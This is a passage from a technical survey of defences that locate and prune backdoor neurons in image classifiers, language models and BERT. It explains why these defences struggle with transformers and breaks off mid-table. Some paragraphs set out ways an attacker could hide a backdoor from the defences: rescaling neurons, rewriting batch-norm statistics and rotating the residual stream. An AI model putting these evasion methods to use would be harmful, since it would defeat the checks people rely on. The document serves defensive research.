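All five methods look for neurons that score unusually high on some measure, rather than for inactive neurons. CLP measures how strongly a picture can change a neuron's value, and ANP measures how strongly a neuron can change the output. In the simplified network from the first section, CLP's measure corresponds to the weights into the trigger neuron, and ANP's corresponds to the weights u(k) out of it. The two tests on pre-activations look for neurons whose values shifted unusually far when the training pictures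 contained the trigger.

ANP and the unlearning methods both change the network's weights to increase its errors on clean pictures. ANP allows only small changes and scales all the weights of a neuron together, while unlearning can change every weight freely. With both, the network tends to fail by giving the target label. This may be because the backdoor can already override the content of a picture, so strengthening it is an efficient way to produce errors.

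The TSBD team's measurements support this explanation. During clean unlearning, neurons' activations rose on triggered pictures but hardly changed on clean ones. The neurons whose weights changed most also tended to be more active on both kinds of picture before unlearning. They were not dormant, so fine-pruning would have removed them late. In their account of ANP, Wu and Wang describe the backdoor neuron as dormant on clean inputs, but ANP doesn't test for this and could also find a neuron that is active on them.

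### Which neurons are guilty

The two unlearning papers contradict each other about which neurons belong to the backdoor. Li and colleagues write that, without the recovery step, the defender should remove the neurons that change least during unlearning, because only the clean neurons unlearn anything. TSBD removes those that change most. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) also treats large changes as a sign of the backdoor, and flags neurons in the network's final layer whose weights change unusually much.

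The evidence for TSBD's choice is better than Li and colleagues' evidence for theirs. When Li and colleagues pruned without recovery, both the attack and most of the clean accuracy disappeared, but removing a large mixture of backdoor and ordinary neurons could have the same effect. The TSBD team compared several rankings with the trigger-activated change that Zheng and colleagues had defined. NWC identified more of the most trigger-responsive neurons than average activation, the Lipschitz bound, ANP's masks or RNP's masks did, at every share of neurons they tried.

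This comparison has a limitation, since a neuron can respond strongly to the trigger without causing the network to output the target label. In their work on pre-activations, Zheng and colleagues define a backdoor neuron by its effect instead. They compare the network's loss on triggered pictures, measured against the correct labels, before and after removing that neuron:

effect of a neuron = loss with the neuron − loss without it

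A large positive value means that removing the neuron helps the network recognise what is really in the picture. But if either of two neurons is enough to produce the target label, removing only one changes little, so this definition misses both. RNP's results on the patch attack suggest that this could matter in practice. Which neurons are identified as backdoored therefore depends on whether the defender removes them one at a time or together.

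### The same defences in other hands

Each method did very well in the paper that introduced it. The TSBD paper reports much worse results from rerunning three of the earlier methods on PreAct-ResNet18 with the settings that BackdoorBench recommends. The table gives the attack success rates that remained on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ANP | CLP | RNP | TSBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a fixed visible patch) | 5.91% | 77.50% | 24.97% | 1.31% |
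| Blended (a faint second picture over the first) | 84.90% | 99.74% | 79.74% | 2.61% |
| Input-aware (a different trigger for each picture) | 1.32% | 2.17% | 1.84% | 1.94% |
| LF (a smooth pattern without sharp edges) | 54.99% | 99.18% | 7.02% | 2.64% |
| SIG (a faint pattern over the whole picture) | 36.43% | 98.91% | 98.27% | 1.27% |
| SSBA (a different faint pattern for each picture) | 60.16% | 68.13% | 17.89% | 1.66% |
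| Trojan (a trigger optimised to excite chosen neurons) | 46.27% | 100.00% | 3.59% | 5.06% |
| WaNet (a slight warping of the picture) | 2.22% | 78.42% | 0.96% | 0.88% |
| Average | 36.53% | 78.01% | 29.28% | 2.18% |

Plain fine-tuning, which doesn't look for backdoor neurons, left an average attack success rate of 34.75% in the same tests. ANP did no better, and CLP did far worse. In their original papers, ANP, CLP and RNP had each reduced the blended attack's success rate to less than 2%. Against SIG, RNP changed neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate.

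This comparison isn't independent, because the team that ran it designed the winning method. They also adapted RNP to the benchmark themselves and gave it a tenth as much clean data as TSBD, because RNP had failed with the larger amount. The older methods may have done poorly partly because their settings were unsuitable, but a defender who can't measure the attack success rate can't tune the settings to reduce it either.

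Even a shared baseline gives different results in different papers. After fine-pruning, the patch attack on CIFAR-10 had a success rate of 2.97% in Zheng and colleagues' experiments with CLP, 5.34% in Wu and Wang's, 15.11% in Li and colleagues' and 57.13% in the TSBD team's, though all four used an 18-layer residual network. Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench because they thought differences in settings were leading to unfair comparisons and sometimes false conclusions. Their benchmark runs 20 attacks and 32 defences on shared code, with five poisoning rates, four types of network and four datasets, for 11,492 combinations of attack and defence.

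### Poisoning rates, networks and datasets

Li and colleagues varied the number of poisoned pictures in the patch attack. With 5,000 poisoned pictures, or 10% of the training set, RNP left an attack success rate of 0.2% and a clean accuracy of 92.2%. With 500, the figures were 5.3% and 84.8%. With 250, RNP removed the attack, but clean accuracy fell to 56.3%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 77.3%. ANP did worse, with a clean accuracy of 14.4% at 250 pictures. Li and colleagues think that a backdoor planted with fewer poisoned pictures is harder to separate from the ordinary neurons.

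CLP was less affected. Zheng and colleagues tested it on five attacks with poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, and the attacks' remaining success rate was never much above 10%. This fits how the measure works, since a sensitive channel can have large weights even if few pictures produced them.

The results also depend on the type of network. RNP worked on ResNet-18, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2, but on EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, it lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 12 points, and ANP lowered it by more than 40. Li and colleagues suspect that a compact network has too few spare neurons to separate the backdoor from everything else.

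In the TSBD team's tests, ANP performed poorly on PreAct-ResNet18. On VGG19-BN it had some of the lowest attack success rates, but it also reduced accuracy. The team suggests that CLP failed because it calculates its measure only where batch normalisation directly follows a convolution. PreAct-ResNet18 orders these layers differently from the ResNet-18 on which Zheng and colleagues had tested CLP.

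None of these experiments included a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model. The KL test would need changes to work on vision transformers, because they normally use a form of normalisation that stores no averages from training.

Results also changed with the dataset. On the German traffic sign dataset, ANP, CLP and RNP all left the blended attack with a success rate above 99%, while the older Neural Cleanse left an average success rate of 1.5% across seven attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, RNP removed the patch attack, but clean accuracy fell from 56% to 22%.

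### Attackers who edit the weights

Li and colleagues tested RNP against two attacks designed to hide the backdoor neurons. In one, the attacker trains the backdoored network to imitate the activations of a clean network. In the other, the attacker runs RNP to find the backdoor neurons, perturbs them and then fine-tunes the network. After RNP, the two attacks had success rates of 13% and 18%, compared with 25% and 54% after ANP.

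An attacker who can edit the finished model has simpler options, such as rescaling the neuron. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, the attacker could change incoming weights of 3 and 4 to 0.6 and 0.8, divide the bias by 5, and raise the outgoing weight from 2 to 10. The neuron's Lipschitz constant would fall from 5 to 1, so CLP might no longer find it. Rescaling doesn't hide the neuron from ANP, which changes weights by a percentage rather than a fixed amount.

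The KL test has a similar weakness. In a finished network, batch normalisation computes

output = γ·(x − m)/s + β

where m and s are the stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. The attacker can replace m and s with the values for clean pictures, then adjust γ and β so that every output stays the same. The mismatch disappears, and the backdoor keeps working.

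Zheng and colleagues excluded weight-modifying attacks from their pre-activation experiments on the grounds that such attacks assume a very powerful attacker. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin showed that backdoors planted by editing the weights directly can lack the signatures these defences rely on.

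## What changes when the neurons belong to a transformer

Fine-pruning and ABS rely on each neuron having one function that a defender can change without disturbing the rest of the network. Fine-pruning also needs neurons that stay at zero on clean inputs. ABS needs a fixed list of labels and few enough neurons to test one at a time. Convolutional image classifiers meet these conditions fairly well, but all of them are harder to meet in transformer language models.

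### Neurons with several functions

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture or a reference to a particular person. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons that respond to one clear feature seem to be rare in large language models.

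They explain this by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. They treat each feature as a direction in the space of the layer's activations. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because one active feature makes others look slightly active too.

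Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then recover it:

h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

In one experiment, x had five features of unequal importance and h had two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and the final ReLU removes any negative interference.

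They also applied a ReLU to h, which turns its entries into proper neurons, and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When they were active 4% of the time or less, a pair of neurons represented each feature. Five neurons form ten different pairs, so each neuron can help represent four features.

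A trigger can be a very rare feature. By this reasoning, training might store it in neurons that also represent ordinary features. The share of poisoned data probably matters. In most of the image experiments, the attacker poisoned about 10% of the training pictures, which makes the trigger a common feature, while the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed are a tiny part of a language model's training text. Importance has the opposite effect from rarity, since the most important features in the toy networks were the last to lose their own neurons. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

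### A trigger shared between two neurons

The best way to store three equally rare and equally important features in two dimensions is to space their directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose one of the three is a trigger and a defender removes the second of the two neurons. A later layer reads the trigger by multiplying the two activations by −0.5 and 0.87, the components of the trigger's direction, and adding the results.

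| Feature in the input | Activations before | Trigger reading before | Activations after zeroing neuron 2 | Trigger reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.25 |
| Benign feature A | (1, 0) | −0.5 | (1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Benign feature B | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.25 |

Before the removal, a ReLU in the later layer could set the negative readings to zero, so only the trigger would register. Afterwards, a quarter of the trigger's signal remains, and the trigger and feature B produce identical activations. If a reading of 0.25 is enough to activate the backdoor, feature B now activates it too, on clean inputs. If it isn't, the backdoor is gone, but the network can no longer distinguish feature B from the trigger.

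Removing the first neuron would be worse, because it deletes feature A completely and leaves the trigger with a reading of 0.75. The defender could do better by subtracting only the part of the activations that lies along the trigger's direction. The trigger's reading would then be zero, while A and B would each keep 75% of their own reading and point in opposite directions. But the defender would need to know the trigger's direction, which is harder to find than a neuron because there are infinitely many possible directions.

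Stimulation can still work in this example. If the input contains feature A and the defender raises neuron 2 to s, the trigger reading becomes −0.5 + 0.87s, while the reading for A stays at 1. The trigger reading is higher once s exceeds about 1.73. That is twice the activation the real trigger causes, so a defender who stopped at realistic values would miss the backdoor.

A ReLU neuron can't have a negative activation, so ReLU neurons can't store features as this triangle. The toy networks with ReLU neurons instead stored three features in two neurons by having one feature activate only neuron 1, another activate only neuron 2, and the third activate both. If the third feature is the trigger, zeroing neuron 2 again turns it into a benign feature. Stimulating neuron 2 completes the trigger's pattern if neuron 1 is already active, but otherwise produces the benign feature that activates only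 neuron 2. ABS keeps the smallest elevation across all clean inputs, so it would probably rank neuron 2 low.

### Word pairs in real language models

*Toy Models of Superposition* used artificial data, but *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes what its researchers believed to be the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model. The model recognised the phrase "social security" through several polysemantic neurons. Each also responded to other things, sometimes more strongly, but those things differed from neuron to neuron. Only "social security" activated them all together, so their combined signal stood out. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) also describes neurons in transformers' MLP layers that each respond to very different inputs.

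Trigger phrases such as "Quartz ledger:" are also combinations of words, and a model could recognise them in the same way. Suppose four neurons each contribute 1 when the trigger phrase is present, any other phrase activates at most one of them, and a later neuron responds when the total exceeds 1.5. Removing one of the four leaves a total of 3, so the backdoor still works. Raising one of them to its usual value of 1 activates the later neuron only if another phrase already activates one of the other three, which brings the total to 2. Raising it above 1.5 would activate the later neuron on any text, but it would also exaggerate everything else that the stimulated neuron represents.

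*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* suggests that merging words into phrases in this way is one of the main jobs of a model's early layers, and predicts that the neurons doing it have unusually large input weights and strongly negative biases. CLP prunes channels with unusually large weights in image models, so the same rule might prune transformer neurons that recognise ordinary phrases.

### The axes of the residual stream

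The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no natural meaning, which is a drawback of testing them instead of MLP neurons, even though an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has only 4,096 of them. An MLP neuron is a meaningful unit because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with neurons during training. The residual stream has no comparable effect, because every component reads from it and writes to it through a matrix that can mix the coordinates in any way.

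*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) argues that one could rotate the residual stream, apply the matching rotation to every matrix that reads or writes it, and get exactly the same function. If a backdoor's trigger lay along (1, 0) in a two-dimensional stream, a 45-degree rotation would move it to (0.71, 0.71). The backdoor would work as before, but its trigger would occupy both coordinates. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a feature in a random direction has only about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of its length in each. An attacker could therefore use a rotation to hide a backdoor from a scan of individual coordinates.

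Real models are not as symmetrical as this argument implies. Tim Dettmers had earlier found that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times those of any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found the same in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates. They also measured kurtosis, which is higher when a set of numbers has more extreme values and equals 3 for a bell curve. It was far above 3 along the model's own axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

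They tested several explanations. The outliers persisted after they changed the normalisation to treat all directions alike. Models trained with randomly rotated streams performed as well as ordinary ones, which is evidence against the idea that the model needs particular axes to avoid rounding errors. The remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it adjusts the update size separately for each weight. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this. A model with 12 million parameters had the outliers when trained with Adam, but a version trained with plain gradient descent had no preferred axes.

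These outliers appear in models that nobody has attacked, so an unusually large coordinate is not evidence of a backdoor.

### Normalisation limits what a stimulus can do

Transformers normalise the residual stream before each block and once more before computing the next-token scores. The two common methods, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, divide the stream vector by a number proportional to its length, so a stimulus also reduces everything else in the stream.

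Suppose the stream has length 10, a stimulated neuron adds a vector of length s at right angles to it, and normalisation scales the total to length 1.

| Stimulus s | Share in the neuron's direction | Share left for the original content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

The first column after s is a smooth curve that levels off at 1, so the stimulation function no longer consists of straight segments. ABS decides where to sample more closely by checking whether three neighbouring points lie on a line, which points on this curve never exactly do.

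The last rows show a more serious problem. If the defender stimulates a neuron strongly enough at the final token position, the original content almost disappears, and the neuron's direction alone determines the next token. Later layers can't correct this, because they also read a normalised stream and their outputs are limited in size. Any neuron that writes to the stream would then produce the same next token on every prompt, even in a model without a backdoor. The defender therefore has to limit the stimulus to values that real text can cause, but can't tell from clean text how high the trigger would push a backdoor neuron.

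Normalisation also affects removal. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied what happens to the score of the correct next token when they remove an attention head. They call the part of the score that the head writes itself its direct effect. If no later head or MLP reacts to the removal, the score changes by

change in score = (S/S′ − 1)·score + (S/S′)·(change in direct effect)

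The final normalisation divides the stream by S before the removal and by S′ after it. Removing a component usually makes the stream shorter, so S is larger than S′ and the normalisation amplifies what is left. For instance, if the score is 12, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.27, so a defender would see the score fall by only about half of the head's contribution.

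In the models Rushing and Nanda tested, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, counting only the tokens where the head mattered most. They describe this figure as a rough indication. They also compared several ways of removing a head in Pythia-160M, a small model. Setting the head's output to zero, as pruning does, shortened the residual stream vector on every one of those tokens. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the score of the token that head had supported.

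They suggest replacing a component's output with something more typical than zero, or keeping S fixed during the experiment. Either would help a defender measure what a suspect neuron contributes. But S is not fixed when people use the pruned model, so the rescaling would also amplify any parts of the backdoor the defender had missed.

### Later layers compensate

Other components can also change their behaviour after one is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might be expected to train it to work with parts missing.

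Rushing and Nanda found the same effect for single attention heads in several families of models, though it was incomplete and varied widely. On some tokens, later components barely compensated for the missing head, while on others they overcompensated and the model did better without it.

One cause is that some later neurons normally cancel part of an earlier component's output. If a component adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the component also stops the subtraction, so the score drops by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons can have a large effect this way. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head from Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible changed with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron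 was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a defender couldn't simply remove a fixed set of compensating neurons first.

Layers also counteract each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the one before it. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

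Patrawala and colleagues then scaled a layer's output up or down before it reached the next layer. The correction grew almost in proportion to the output, up to twice the normal level, and began to weaken beyond that. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer sometimes did the opposite and added part of the missing content, especially early in the model.

The correction was selective. If a small change Δ lies in a direction to which the next layer responds with a factor λ, the total change after that layer is

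Δ + λ·Δ = (1 + λ)·Δ

In the strongest directions of a layer's output, λ was often close to −1, which cancels the change completely, or around 0.5, which increases it by half. The effect of stimulating a neuron may therefore depend as much on the direction it writes in as on its role. A backdoor's signal must survive these corrections for the backdoor to work, so its neurons may write mainly in directions that later layers leave unchanged or reinforce. That would help the defender, but none of these experiments used a backdoored model, and the corrections apply to whole layers rather than single neurons.

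### Neurons that are rarely at zero

Most current language models use the gated MLPs introduced in the first section. From the calculation that Li and colleagues give for a whole layer, the activation of a single neuron is

a = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the normalised residual stream, and g and u are two lists of weights. The first factor is the gate. SiLU resembles ReLU, but it is a smooth curve that dips to about −0.28 before it approaches zero on the negative side. These values show how it behaves inside a neuron:

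| g·x | u·x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |
| −6 | 2 | −0.03 |

The activation is exactly zero only if one of the two sums is, which almost never happens with real inputs. A gated neuron's activation can be close to zero, as in the last row, but the defender has to choose how close counts as dormant.

Averages are also misleading. A neuron that alternates between 5.72 and −5.72 is never idle, but its average activation is zero, so fine-pruning would remove it among the first. Averaging the absolute values fixes this, but a neuron that is very active on only a few inputs can still have a low average.

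Fine-tuning on clean data cannot change a dormant ReLU neuron, but it can sometimes change a neuron with a smooth gate, which is an advantage for the defender. When g·x is −6, the slope of SiLU is about −0.012, so fine-tuning can still change the neuron, though slowly. When g·x is −20, the slope is so small that the neuron is as well protected as a dormant ReLU neuron.

Stimulation now has to search negative activations too, because a backdoor might work by making an activation strongly negative. Even if the gate used ReLU, the activation would be a product of two sums that both depend on the input. Such a product follows a parabola along a straight line of inputs, so the exact layer-by-layer calculation of turn points would no longer work.

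### Dead neurons and word detectors

Some language models use plain ReLU neurons, which makes dormancy easy to define. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied one such family, Meta's OPT models, with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran more than 20 million tokens of text through the models, including encyclopedia articles, code, legal documents and mathematics.

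Many neurons were "dead", meaning they never activated on the text Voita and colleagues used. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% were dead. The layers with many dead neurons were all in the first half of the model, and larger models had more dead neurons. Voita and colleagues write that these neurons may be unable to activate, or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the text. A neuron that detects a secret trigger would also appear dead if the text didn't contain the trigger.

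A defender who prunes dormant neurons would therefore have a huge number of candidates, and using a smaller sample of text would add more. If a word occurs once per million tokens, a random sample of 100,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of not containing it. The neurons that recognise the word would then appear dormant, and removing them would not lower the model's accuracy on that sample. No practical sample covers everything that people might write, whereas even a small clean dataset covers everything a ten-class image classifier has to recognise.

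The length of the clean prompts matters too. Voita and colleagues found neurons that respond to a token's position, regardless of the text's content. Some are active only after a certain point in the text, so they would appear dormant to a defender who used only short prompts.

Other neurons were active but extremely selective. In the largest model, Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons that respond to only one to five tokens and almost always respond when one of those tokens appears. Each neuron's tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. The researchers also found neurons that detect sequences of two or three tokens.

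When the "weather" neuron is active, it raises the scores of words that might come next, such as "patterns" and "conditions", and lowers the score of "weather" itself. Over 80% of the token-detecting neurons wrote to the residual stream in a direction away from the token they detect.

A harmless neuron that detects a rare word is hard to tell apart from a trigger detector. It meets both predictions of the backdoor hypothesis, because it is inactive on almost all clean text and stimulating it favours a particular set of outputs. The defender therefore has to check whether stimulation causes abnormal behaviour, such as abandoning a refusal, or just a normal completion, such as "patterns" after "weather".

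These dedicated neurons seem to conflict with the view that most neurons in language models are polysemantic. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle simple patterns such as individual words, which are few enough to have their own neurons, while later layers represent complex ideas, which are far more numerous. A backdoor might then have an identifiable trigger detector in an early layer, while the neurons that produce the hidden behaviour also serve other purposes. But *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* shows that even in an early layer, several neurons can jointly represent a phrase.

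The results may also depend on small details of the architecture. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which normalises after each block instead of before, was the only one with no dead neurons.

### What stimulation should raise

ABS looks for a neuron that raises the score of one label on every clean input. In a language model, the closest equivalent to a label is the next token, so a scanner could look for a neuron that always raises the score of the same token. That might detect a backdoor that always produces the same sentence. It would work less well on the "SUDO" backdoor from the first section, because the replies to requests for a hacking program and for fake news are different.

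The defender could measure the probability of a whole passage instead. For a chosen reply with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the stimulation function would be

Z(x) = Σ log p(y_t | prompt, y₁, …, y_(t−1))

where the model calculates each probability p with the neuron set to x. This produces a single number per prompt, as a label's score does, but the defender must already know which reply to look for. A defender who suspects a missing safeguard could use harmful requests as prompts and compare an opening such as "Sure, here is" with one such as "I cannot". That would miss backdoors that switch the model to German or make it produce gibberish.

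The most general option is to generate full replies and have another model judge whether the behaviour has changed. The result is the share of replies judged to have changed, which doesn't vary smoothly, so small changes in the neuron may have no visible effect. Generating and judging full replies also takes far more computation.

Each of these measures could raise false alarms. In a clean model, stimulating a neuron involved in agreement might make compliance more likely, and stimulating one involved in German text might make the model answer in German. Such neurons would resemble the natural triggers in image classifiers, like the antlers that made networks predict "deer".

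The defender also has to choose the token positions at which to stimulate a neuron, because it has a separate activation at each one. The real trigger probably activates the neuron that detects it where the trigger appears, and attention heads then carry the information to later positions. Stimulating that neuron only at the end of the prompt bypasses those heads, while stimulating it at every position may disrupt the whole reply. Stimulation could therefore reveal a backdoor neuron at one position but not at another.

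### Hundreds of thousands of neurons

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, list the number of MLP neurons in several models. Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 in total. Suppose that a defender tests each neuron on 100 prompts at 20 activation levels:

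352,256 × 100 × 20 = 704,512,000 partial forward passes

The numbers of prompts and levels are illustrative. At an assumed 1,000 partial passes per second, the scan would take about eight days. That might be acceptable for an important model, and ABS already needed five hours to stimulate the neurons of one face recogniser. But if the defender also generates 50 tokens per test to judge the reply, the scan needs about 35 billion token steps.

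Testing pairs, which might reveal a trigger shared between two neurons, is much harder:

352,256 × 352,255 / 2 ≈ 62 billion pairs

With the same 100 prompts and all 400 combinations of 20 levels for each neuron, this would take about 2.5 quadrillion partial passes.

Gradients could make the search for single neurons much cheaper. If a neuron has the activation a on a clean prompt, the effect of changing it to x is approximately

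Z(x) ≈ Z(a) + (x − a) · ∂Z/∂a

One backward pass gives the derivative ∂Z/∂a for every neuron, so a defender can test each output on 100 prompts with only 100 forward and 100 backward passes.

This approximation is accurate only for small changes, and a backdoor may respond only to large ones. In the invented example from the section on ABS, the target label's score was flat between activations of 20 and 50, then rose from 0.1 to 1.2 at 70. The derivative at 20 is zero, so the gradient shortcut would predict no effect at 70 and miss this neuron, although the true effect is 1.1.

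Integrated gradients, the method that Ali and colleagues used, reduces this error by averaging the derivative over several points on a path. For one neuron, the exact relationship is

Z(x) − Z(a) = ∫ from a to x of (∂Z/∂v) dv

In the invented example, the derivative is zero from 20 to 50 and 0.055 from 50 to 70. Integrating it along the path gives 20 × 0.055 = 1.1, the correct answer.

Ali and colleagues searched Llama-2-7B for neurons that produce confident answers through shortcuts specific to one dataset, not for backdoors. Scoring all the model's MLP neurons took 4.38 seconds per example, so 100 prompts would take about seven minutes. Removing the highest-scoring neurons from a single layer raised the model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 70.52% to 78.12%.

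Ali and colleagues scale a neuron's weight from zero to its normal value, which measures how much the neuron contributes to the current answer. A trigger neuron that barely activates on clean prompts contributes almost nothing, so it would get a low score. To scan for backdoors, a defender would instead have to scale the neuron's activation from its clean value up to the level the trigger causes, which is unknown.

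Keeping the calculation fast is also hard. An exact calculation for one neuron holds the others fixed, so every neuron needs its own set of passes, and the total computation is again close to that of the full scan. To score hundreds of thousands of neurons in a few seconds, a program has to move many of them along the path together, so the result includes their effects on each other.

A defender could combine the two approaches by using gradients to choose 1,000 neurons and then stimulating only those. With 100 prompts and 20 levels, this would take two million partial passes instead of 704 million. But if the defender measured gradients only at clean activations, a neuron like the one in the invented example would not be chosen, so it would not be tested.

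## Text classifiers built on BERT

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, falls between an image classifier and a chat model. It is a transformer, with the attention heads, residual stream and MLP neurons described in the previous section, but it is an encoder, so it turns text into vectors instead of writing a continuation. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, a developer adds a small classifier on top of BERT and fine-tunes the whole model on labelled reviews. BERT places a special classification token at the start of every text, and the classifier usually reads only that token's final vector.

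A text classifier built on BERT chooses from a fixed list of labels, as an image classifier does. A backdoor therefore has a target label, so researchers can count successful attacks without judging generated text. They can also use a label's score as the stimulation function again. If the neuron tests fail on BERT, the cause is probably the transformer rather than the open-ended output of a chat model.

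BERT is also small. Its standard version has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and 36,864 MLP neurons, about a tenth as many as Llama-2-7B has.

In the pruning experiments on BERT below, the attacker plants a backdoor in the model before publishing it. A user downloads the model and fine-tunes it on clean text. The backdoor often survives fine-tuning because the trigger rarely occurs in that text.

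### Looking for dormant neurons

The most direct test would be to fine-prune the MLP neurons. Pleiter et al. (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, did this with transformers that classify rows of a table instead of text. They pruned only the MLP layers, because pruning the attention layers too doubled the loss of clean accuracy. They had to remove half of the output neurons in the MLP layers before the backdoor disappeared, and clean accuracy fell gradually as they pruned.

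Pleiter et al. did not see the flat phase that fine-pruning relies on in image classifiers, and suggest that the same neurons handle clean data and the trigger. After fine-tuning, their model had lost only a little clean accuracy, but they had the trigger and so could stop pruning as soon as the attack failed. A defender without the trigger would not know when to stop.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) reports a worse result for language models. Pruning a few dormant neurons lowered clean accuracy without weakening the triggers, and pruning more of them severely damaged both clean accuracy and the backdoor. Nobody seems to have published a study of which individual neurons are dormant in BERT's MLP layers, so it is unclear whether triggers and ordinary text use the same neurons or whether dormant neurons matter more in BERT than in image classifiers.

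### Pruning heads instead of neurons

Most work on BERT applies the idea of dormancy to attention heads. Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, built on an earlier finding that a trigger word can take over a head's attention. They planted a backdoor in BERT with four rare letter strings, including "bb", as triggers. When they added "bb" to a short negative review, five of the 12 heads in the last layer directed over 90% of the classification token's attention to "bb".

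A head's attention weights show how much it takes from each token, and they always add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues measure how unevenly a head distributes them with the variance:

variance = Σ (a_j − 1/n)² / (n − 1)

a_j is the classification token's attention to token j, and n is the number of tokens. This invented example has four tokens. The last column gives the Euclidean length of the vector of attention weights, √(Σ a_j²).

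| Attention weights | Variance | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

On texts of 256 tokens, the variance of a head's attention weights can be at most about 0.0039. One head in the last layer averaged over 0.0035 on texts with the trigger and less than 0.0005 on clean ones. Zhao and colleagues considered this head equivalent to a neuron that is dormant on clean inputs. The comparison is imperfect because a head with evenly spread attention still passes on an average of all the tokens, whereas a neuron at zero passes on nothing.

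Their defence, PURE, has two steps. The defender first fine-tunes the suspect BERT on clean text, calculates each head's average variance and removes heads from the lowest variance up until accuracy falls below 85%. They then return to the downloaded model, remove the same heads from it and fine-tune it with a penalty on concentrated attention:

loss = L + μ·Σ λ_l·‖A‖

L is the classification loss, and ‖A‖ is the norm of a head's attention weights. The sum runs over the remaining heads. μ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λ_l makes it stronger in layers whose heads have low variance.

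The penalty is for heads that pruning misses. One head attended mainly to the word "bad" in a clean review, but to "bb" when the trigger was present. Its variance on the clean review was high, so a defender would prune it late, like the active backdoor neurons that defeated pruning in image classifiers.

The two steps use almost the same measure, because

‖A‖² = (n − 1)·variance + 1/n

Reducing the length therefore also reduces the variance. But the defender can apply the penalty only to clean text, so the penalty limits attention to the trigger only if the head still spreads its attention when the text contains words that were absent from training.

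### Which step removes the backdoor

Zhao and colleagues tested PURE on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They measured the label flip rate, also called the attack success rate, which is the share of negative reviews with the trigger that the classifier labels positive.

The table covers four types of attack on BERT. BadNets uses rare letter strings as triggers. The layer-wise attack uses the same triggers but trains the backdoor into every layer so it survives fine-tuning better. The syntactic attack rewrites each review to begin with a subordinate clause, and the style attack rewrites it in the style of the Bible. "Other data" means the attacker planted the backdoor using a collection of film reviews other than the user's. "Pruning only" and "penalty only" both include fine-tuning.

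| Attack | Clean BERT | Plain fine-tuning | Higher learning rate | Pruning only | Penalty only | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
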